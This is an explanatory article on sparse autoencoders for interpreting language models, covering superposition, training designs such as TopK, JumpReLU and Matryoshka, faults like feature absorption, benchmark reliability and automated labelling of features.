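# Making sparse autoencoder features understandable and steerable as AI models grow

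## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what is it meant to do for people?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a much larger one, usually a language model. That activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a short list of active units from a very large set. Researchers call these units features, and if the method works, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a remark that somebody has flaws. People can then read the features to see what the model is representing while it runs, and turn them up or down to change what it does.

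Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by breaking down their computation. These networks are hard to explain because nobody designs their parts. Engineers write a training procedure, and the procedure produces the network. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts this with car design, where engineers can reason about safety because they specified the components.

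### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a fixed-length list of numbers for each token. This list is called the activation and is written as a vector x, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the input to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as one such vector, for one token at one layer. The vectors that run from layer to layer have 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and thousands in bigger models.

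Each layer contains a feed-forward block (an MLP) whose hidden units are the neurons. The obvious way to understand a model is to work out what each neuron responds to, but this works only some of the time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles, and traced how the network builds them out of simpler line detectors. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not to something subtle that cats and cars share.

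A neuron like this is polysemantic, and it makes whatever it connects to harder to analyze. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single connection between them is really 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. The problem seems to be worse in language models. In a small one that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

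### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders rest on two guesses about why neurons look like this. One is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not be the direction of any single neuron, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

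x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here each a is a direction representing a concept, and each z is how strongly that concept applies. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline's vector should contain some amount of the concepts for tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, an event in England and a decisive victory, and almost none of the many thousands of other concepts the model can represent.

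The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". There is also a decent engineering argument. Most of what a network computes is weighted sums, so if a concept lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the hypothesis combines two claims, and SAEs rely on both. Linear representation is the claim that activations are sums of the kind described above. Linear accessibility is the stronger claim that a simple weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover a concept's strength.

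The other guess is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model clearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d, so a network can give every concept its own direction if it tolerates some interference, where the presence of one concept makes others look faintly present too. Interference is a small problem if concepts are sparse, because two concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

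Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed a network storing more concepts than it has dimensions, using an example small enough to draw. They gave it five artificial concepts of varying importance to store in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and toy experiments can't settle that. Mathematics can settle whether there is room for the extra concepts. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m concepts are active at once, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to store them all and read them out linearly. Squaring the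 number of concepts therefore only doubles the neurons needed, while doubling how many are active at once quadruples them. Real models could be storing concepts this way, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron would respond somewhat to every direction that partly aligns with it. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron comes on for just one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it comes on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though nothing is in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*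 adds a simpler case, in which concepts are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. The distinction matters in practice because only superposition requires a dictionary with more entries than the model has dimensions. By late 2026, some researchers were disputing whether superposition is the right explanation at all.

### How the autoencoder works

Suppose both guesses are right. Then the job is to find the directions, given only a great many activations. Nobody supplies a list of concepts. The autoencoder has two halves, and the first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a code z:

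z = f(W_e x + b_e)

The matrix W_e has one row per feature. Multiplying by it takes the dot product of x with each row, which measures how far x points that feature's way. The vector b_e shifts those scores up or down, and f discards the weak ones. In the original version f is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a constant plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength in z. This is the form that the linear representation hypothesis proposes for activations. The features together are called the dictionary, and there are usually several times as many of them as the activation has dimensions, often far more.

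Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the features used, which pushes most of z to exactly zero. Shu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. Raising λ makes fewer features come on per token, which tends to make them easier to interpret but worsens the reconstruction.

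A case with two dimensions and three features shows what the sparsity is for. Let the features' directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, and leave out the constants. The activation to encode is x = (1.2, 1.6). The dot products are:

- with (1, 0): 1.2
- with (0, 1): 1.6
- with (0.6, 0.8): 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0

The TopK rule with k = 1 keeps only the largest score and sets the others to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, one of many training variants, in place of the sparsity penalty. Here the code is (0, 0, 2.0), and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly x. The two axis features could also rebuild x exactly, but their strengths would total 2.8 rather than 2.0, so the sparsity penalty would also favour using the single feature.

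The scores of 1.2 and 1.6 on the axes are interference. If all three features stay on, the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer, because it counts the same content twice. The third feature alone also won't reconstruct most activations exactly. If x is (1.2, 1.0), that feature still scores highest, at 1.52, but the reconstruction is (0.912, 1.216), which is 0.36 away from x.

The model may have produced (1.2, 1.6) by combining two separate concepts, one on each axis, and the activation alone can't rule that out. The autoencoder reports one feature because it is trained to use few features, so its answer is correct only to the extent that the model's own concepts are sparse.

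More powerful algorithms exist for finding sparse codes, but Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find structure the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is built much like a layer of the model, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can.

### The first dictionaries

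Most later work builds on *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues trained a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, collected 8 billion of its activations, and used them to learn dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds similarly. When the team fed the model the numbers from one to ten and held the feature at its maximum value, a form of steering now known as clamping, the output shifted toward Arabic script. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a near-identical feature.

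The authors say they chose that example because it is easy to check. To assess more typical features, one of them scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that he couldn't even form a hypothesis. The median for features, taken at a range of activation strengths, was 12. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and a one-layer model.

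Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had independently reached similar results a few weeks earlier, on Pythia models with many layers. One of their features responds to apostrophes, and deleting it mainly makes the model less likely to write the "s" that follows in a word like "let's". Their features beat neurons and other standard decompositions on an automated test of interpretability, but the advantage shrank in the later layers and nearly disappeared by the last.

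### What people want from a feature

By June 2024 OpenAI had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, its large model from 2023. In the short term, OpenAI hoped that features would help people monitor and steer language models. In the long run, it hoped that interpretability would give "strong assurances" about how powerful models behave, enough to raise people's trust in them significantly. The long-run goal is much harder to meet, because one good feature is enough to notice that a model is representing something worrying, but being assured that it is representing nothing worrying requires all of its features.

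The same announcement listed three limitations that are still worth checking for in any claim about features. First, many of the features were hard to interpret. Some were active in no clear pattern and some in places unrelated to their apparent meaning, and OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. This leaves open how anyone can find out what a feature means. Second, the dictionary didn't capture all of the model's behaviour. GPT-4 got noticeably worse when it ran on the rebuilt activations, and OpenAI thought full coverage of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, so it is unclear whether dictionaries can grow as fast as models do. Third, an SAE describes only one point in the model, in this case a layer five-sixths of the way through. Researchers still had to work out how the model computes a feature and what later layers do with it.

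People want three separate things from sparse autoencoder features, which are to understand each feature, to use it for control, and to have a complete set. Bricken and colleagues had nearly the same criteria for a good decomposition, asking that people be able to understand each feature's causes and effects, and that the features account for much of what the layer does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies with a similar set of distinctions and concluded that success on one doesn't imply success on another.

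A person could understand a feature but be unable to steer the model with it. An SAE learns from activations alone, so a feature could track some regularity of the text that the rest of the model ignores, and turning it up would do nothing. People can also steer a model without understanding it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the model's answer by a route the model doesn't use when left alone, so its success didn't explain how the model normally works.

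Completeness is the easiest of the three to achieve on its own. A layer's neurons already describe its activity with no error, but they are what people couldn't read in the first place. A big enough dictionary has the same problem. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could rebuild everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, but it would have no structure to study.

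## How does the way a dictionary is trained affect how readable its features are?

Reconstruction and sparsity are stand-ins for what people want from features, so a change to training can improve both without making the features easier to read. Researchers usually judge a new design by whether it lowers reconstruction error at the same sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. The designs that followed the first dictionaries mostly did better on this comparison, but their effect on readability is more mixed.

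### Deciding which features are active

The original loss includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the features' strengths. This sum is a convenient substitute for the number of active features because, unlike a count, it changes smoothly during training. But the penalty is larger for strong features than for weak ones, which distorts the strengths. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one feature's direction, with length 2. The loss is then (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE gives a strength of 1.8. A feature whose true strength is 0.3 comes out at 0.1, and any feature with a true strength below 0.2 comes out at zero.

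This bias is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) addresses it by separating the encoder's decision about whether a feature is active from its estimate of how strongly the feature is active, and applying the penalty only to the decision.

The TopK rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring features on each token, needs no penalty and so avoids shrinkage. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping the features an SAE had marked as active and adjusting only their strengths to get the best reconstruction. The best strengths were higher on average than the reported ones in SAEs with the L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. TopK also lets researchers choose L0 in advance instead of searching for the λ that produces it.

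Some evidence suggests that TopK also makes features easier to understand, by removing weak activations that don't fit a feature's meaning. Gao and colleagues described features by simple patterns of tokens. The patterns accounted for a share of each feature's activations that was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision.

TopK's drawback is that it gives every token exactly k features, however much or little there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with feature scores of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1. In one SAE the researchers trained,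 some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens a text, where the model has little to represent.

A batch rule is awkward after training because the features reported for a token would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to one fixed threshold for all features and keep any score above it.

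JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold from the start and learn a separate one for each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate this with a feature that scores high when its concept is present and low, but still above zero, when it is absent. Say the scores are 2.0 and 0.6. ReLU leaves the feature on in both cases. Lowering the encoder's constant by 0.6 turns the feature off when the concept is absent, but also reduces its activation to 1.4 when the concept is present. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 changes the 0.6 to 0 and leaves the 2.0 as it is.

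JumpReLU training also penalises the count of active features directly. Moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for most tokens, so there is usually no slope for training to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the average loss from the few tokens whose scores fall very close to the threshold. The threshold rises if those borderline activations improve the reconstruction by less than the penalty λ, and falls if they improve it by more.

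In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK at a given L0 (the average number of features active per token). But JumpReLU and TopK both produced more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such features tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, which is at most 78 features. If there were 78, each active on a tenth of tokens, a reader looking at one token's active features would find about eight of them on average.

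Randomly picked features from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally interpretable, both to human raters and under automated scoring. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test the interpretability of BatchTopK features, but expected it to match TopK's because the designs are so similar. So work on activation rules has mainly made feature strengths more accurate and given better control of L0, without making features obviously clearer.

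### Dead features

A dictionary can also end up with far fewer usable features than it started with. Some features stop activating during training, and a feature that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no information about how to improve it. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. They also cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive.

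They used two countermeasures. One was to start each feature's encoder row as a copy of its decoder column. The other was an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features something to do:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is the part of x that the active features failed to rebuild, and ê is a reconstruction of e from dead features alone, usually the 512 with the highest scores. The weight α is small, usually 1/32. Because dead features affect this loss, training can move them toward content that the rest of the dictionary misses. In the dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, only 7% ended up dead, though that is still about 1.1 million. The auxiliary loss makes more of the dictionary usable, but it rewards revived features only for reducing the leftover error and does nothing to make them easier to understand.

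### Features that split and features with holes

Two other faults matter more to anyone interpreting features, because an affected feature can look good. Both come from applying a sparsity objective to hierarchical concepts, where the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

Feature splitting happens when one concept in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. It can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an example from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. In one of its dictionaries, one feature detects words that begin with lowercase l and another detects words that begin with capital L. Both features are easy to find, and having two is better for some purposes.

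Splitting is more of a problem when the dictionary loses the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new feature is readable, but the dictionary no longer has one for punctuation in general, even if the language model still uses that concept.

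Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature survives, but it fails to activate in some cases where a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found their main example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Feature 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Yet it does not activate on "short", which the model can spell easily. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

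To see whether feature 1085 was also supplying the first letter, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept, to find a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on the words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

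Then they deleted features one at a time while the model named the first letters of words. For "short", deleting feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, deleting the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 therefore encoded the first letter as well as the word.

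A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the word "short". The activation for "short" is s + w. A person would want two active features, one for s and one for w, each with strength 1. But the SAE can instead use a single feature pointing along s + w and still reconstruct the activation perfectly. This reduces the number of active features from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

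The S feature must now stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include s twice. An encoder row of s − w achieves this, because it scores 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short". The loss is lower, but the S feature no longer activates on every word that starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues got the same result in a toy experiment with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When they made one concept occur only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped responding whenever the more specific concept was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so a better optimiser wouldn't prevent it.

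Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. It also covers only first letters, so it provides little evidence of how often concepts like deception or bias are absorbed.

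Absorption doesn't show up when people interpret a feature in the usual way, by looking at the texts that activate it most. For feature 6510, those would be words starting with S, and the list would not reveal that "short" was missing. This matters most if someone wants to use a feature as an alarm, which has to go off in every case.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, to remove the incentive for absorption. They train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. In their main experiment the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Every one of the five has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the loss adds up all five errors:

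loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

The training loss also includes an auxiliary term for dead features. Features in the smallest dictionary are used in all five reconstructions, so they reduce the loss most when they represent broad concepts that occur often. Features found only in the largest dictionary are used in just one reconstruction and can represent more specific concepts.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S feature but no feature for the word "short". When the word appears, the smallest dictionary's squared error is 2 if the S feature is inactive, since both s and w are missing, and 1 if it is active. Training therefore favours activating it. Including s in the feature for "short" then has no benefit, because the larger dictionaries would count s twice. This only works if the general feature is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both first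 appear in the same dictionary, the incentive to include s in the feature for "short" remains.

One example of the effect is a feature for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, it responded to "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of about 25,000 features had specific features for the names and a general feature that still responded to them.

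On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Automated scoring rated individual features about equally interpretable in both dictionaries. Training took about 50% longer. This looks like a good trade for most readers, who lose two percentage points of reconstruction but get general features that mean what they appear to mean.

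Matryoshka features were also less likely to point in similar directions, which suggests less composition, a third fault in which an SAE merges concepts such as "red" and "triangle" into one feature for red triangles. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

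### Does better reconstruction mean better features?

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse but seem to have better features, so reconstruction may be a poor way to judge designs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested the link between reconstruction and feature quality more broadly. They trained over 200 SAEs and ran eight tests on them. The SAEs covered seven designs: ReLU with the L1 penalty, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and P-annealing, which adjusts the form of the penalty during training.

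| Test | What the researchers do | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the model on rebuilt activations and measure how well it predicts text | The dictionary keeps what the model needs |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description where it is active | The description fits the feature |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a known concept on between one and five features | A few features capture the concept |
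| Absorption | Look for words where the first-letter feature is silent and another feature replaces it | General features have no holes |
| RAVEL | Copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to move Paris to Japan while keeping its language French | Related facts have separate features |
| Unlearning | Clamp biology features to negative values, then test biology and other subjects | The features isolate one subject |
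| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then delete the gender features | A few features hold the whole unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the features for one class and retest classifiers for all classes | Each class has features of its own |

Even loss recovered, the test closest to reconstruction, can make a dictionary look better than it is. It sets 0% at the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros, which is so severe that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues report that their largest GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on the rebuilt activations predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

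On Gemma 2 2B, at L0 below 100, BatchTopK gave the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Reconstruction was not a reliable guide to the other tests, where the designs ranked in a clearly different order. Matryoshka came first on five of the eight tests, especially at L0 between 40 and 200. P-annealing had less absorption than Gated despite its worse reconstruction. ReLU SAEs with L0 above 200 were the best at capturing a known concept in a single feature.

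Dictionary size also involves a tradeoff. Karvonen and colleagues found that increasing it from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. So individual features get easier to describe while general ones get less dependable, and anyone who looked only at the descriptions would see just the improvement. L0 involves a similar tradeoff, since lower values often make features easier for people to interpret but increase absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable middle range.

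*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited several of these tests and concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP. In some settings, scores on both fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, so that he could construct a perfectly correct dictionary. SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

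SCR and TPP are two of the five tests that Matryoshka won, which leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin found sparse probing fairly trustworthy, but it stops distinguishing good dictionaries from very good ones. In the artificial setting, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest version of the test, even though their features were still well short of matching the true directions. He didn't audit the absorption test. The best remaining argument for Matryoshka is therefore its tenfold reduction in absorption. That reduction is too large to be noise, but researchers have measured it only on spelling.

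Most measures can't reliably detect smaller differences between designs. When Chanin compared four versions of Matryoshka, training each from three random starts, only seven of 34 measures showed reliable differences between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best for each random start. If a paper trains only one SAE per variant and reports a small gain on such a measure, the gain is probably due to chance.

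But SAEBench's central conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same gap between reconstruction and feature quality in artificial data, where they knew the true features. The clearest case was the Matching Pursuit SAE, a design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Matching pursuit picks the feature that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. This more powerful encoder improved reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder in 2023 partly because they worried about a similar problem.

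### Transcoders, newer designs and open collections

An SAE of any of these designs describes what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder describes a step of computation. It has the same parts as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input it predicts what a layer does with that input. If x is the input to a feed-forward block and y is the block's output, the transcoder computes a sparse code from x, decodes it into a prediction ŷ, and trains on

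loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder feature's encoder row shows what the block's input must contain for the feature to activate, and its decoder column shows what the feature adds to the output. An SAE trained on the block's output could only show that something was present there, not how the block produced it. But a transcoder may predict the right output through a different computation from the block's.

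TopK, JumpReLU and nesting work on the sparse code, so researchers can use them in transcoders too. Training for sparsity also encourages transcoders to absorb general features into specific ones, since activating one feature instead of two still makes the code sparser. SAEBench didn't include a transcoder among its seven designs, so its results don't show whether transcoders absorb features less than sparse autoencoders do.

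Newer designs have tended to keep an established activation rule and change other parts of the method. The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses it, but adds a timescale for each feature because some of the information a model represents lasts for many tokens and some for only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes BatchTopK with the same switch to a fixed threshold after training.

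Large open collections change more slowly because retraining hundreds of dictionaries is expensive. Karvonen and colleagues released SAEs of all seven designs, but for only one layer of each of two small models. Gemma Scope covers far more, with SAEs throughout the layers of Gemma 2, and Chanin still used one of its JumpReLU dictionaries as his standard example in 2026. Chanin and colleagues also found feature 6510 in Gemma Scope, so people who look up features there should expect some of the general ones not to activate on every input that fits their descriptions.

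## How do people find out what a feature means, and can the label be trusted?

Training gives each feature an encoder row and a decoder column, but no label. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For large dictionaries, they have a language model do this, which is called automated interpretation. The labels often describe a feature's strongest examples well, but they are less reliable for its other activations and least reliable for what the feature does inside the model.

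### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open-source version of the whole procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first run a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. One feature is active in phrases such as "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". A person who read a few of these would guess that the feature has to do with going back.

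A language model called the explainer then makes the same kind of guess. It gets 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common. It described this feature as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often "a return, reversal, or shift in position". Paulo and colleagues estimate the cost at $200 per million features.

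The choice of text affects which features can get a label. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated in those 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% stayed inactive. So a feature can look dead just because the sample lacks the text that activates it. The 32-token excerpts are also too short to reveal a feature that tracks something over several pages.

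### Testing the label

A fluent description can still be wrong, so the last step is to test it. The oldest test is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for GPT-2's neurons. A language model is given the label but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

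Suppose the feature above has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the words "were forced to retreat". A prediction of 0, 0, 0 and 10 gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A prediction of 0, 10, 0 and 0 gets −0.33 because it places the activity on "forced" instead of "retreat", even though the label led to the right phrase.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few texts, mostly ones where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues criticize this focus on active texts. They argue that a label should above all help someone tell when the feature is active and when it isn't, since a typical feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of texts.

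They proposed several tests that take less compute, and two have become common. In detection, a scorer model reads the label and a mix of excerpts, and decides for each excerpt whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Both of the predictions above would count as correct, since both place the activity somewhere in the phrase. In fuzzing, the excerpts have certain tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but leaves out the context in which they activate the feature can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both.

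Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection need less compute than simulation and match human judgement about as well. But with correlations of this size, a bad label can still score well.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

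The easiest way to label a feature is to look only at the texts that activate it most. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces concise, specific labels that are good at ruling out inactive texts but miss many weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of activations covers more cases but sometimes gives a label too broad to be useful. One of their features, in the first layer of a model, had a label covering proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which includes nearly every noun. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5.

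If researchers also test the label only on the strongest examples, they won't notice the problem, because the label was written to fit those examples.

The inactive examples can also be too easy. For example, feature 6510, the "starts with S" feature from Gemma Scope, does not activate on "short". A scorer who expected it to activate on every S-word would misjudge an excerpt only if "short" were the only S-word in it, and few random excerpts are like that.

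A label can sound reasonable but do little to help people tell similar texts apart. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a harder test, in which people read a label and then choose which of two similar texts activates the feature. Three annotators each judged 50 features. On average, they got 43.67 right with labels from SAEExplainer, a model trained for the purpose, and 31.67 with labels from another method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would have given 25.

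### How much a score tells you

An automated score is only useful for choosing a feature if the feature would get a similar score again. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the evaluation while changing one thing at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples from it, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. They estimated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor.

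| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each cell the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

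The results for the random draw are the most worrying, because a feature's meaning shouldn't depend on which examples a program picked. On simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. Some change in scores between different bodies of text is expected, since a feature for computer code will naturally do worse on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of ordinary web text.

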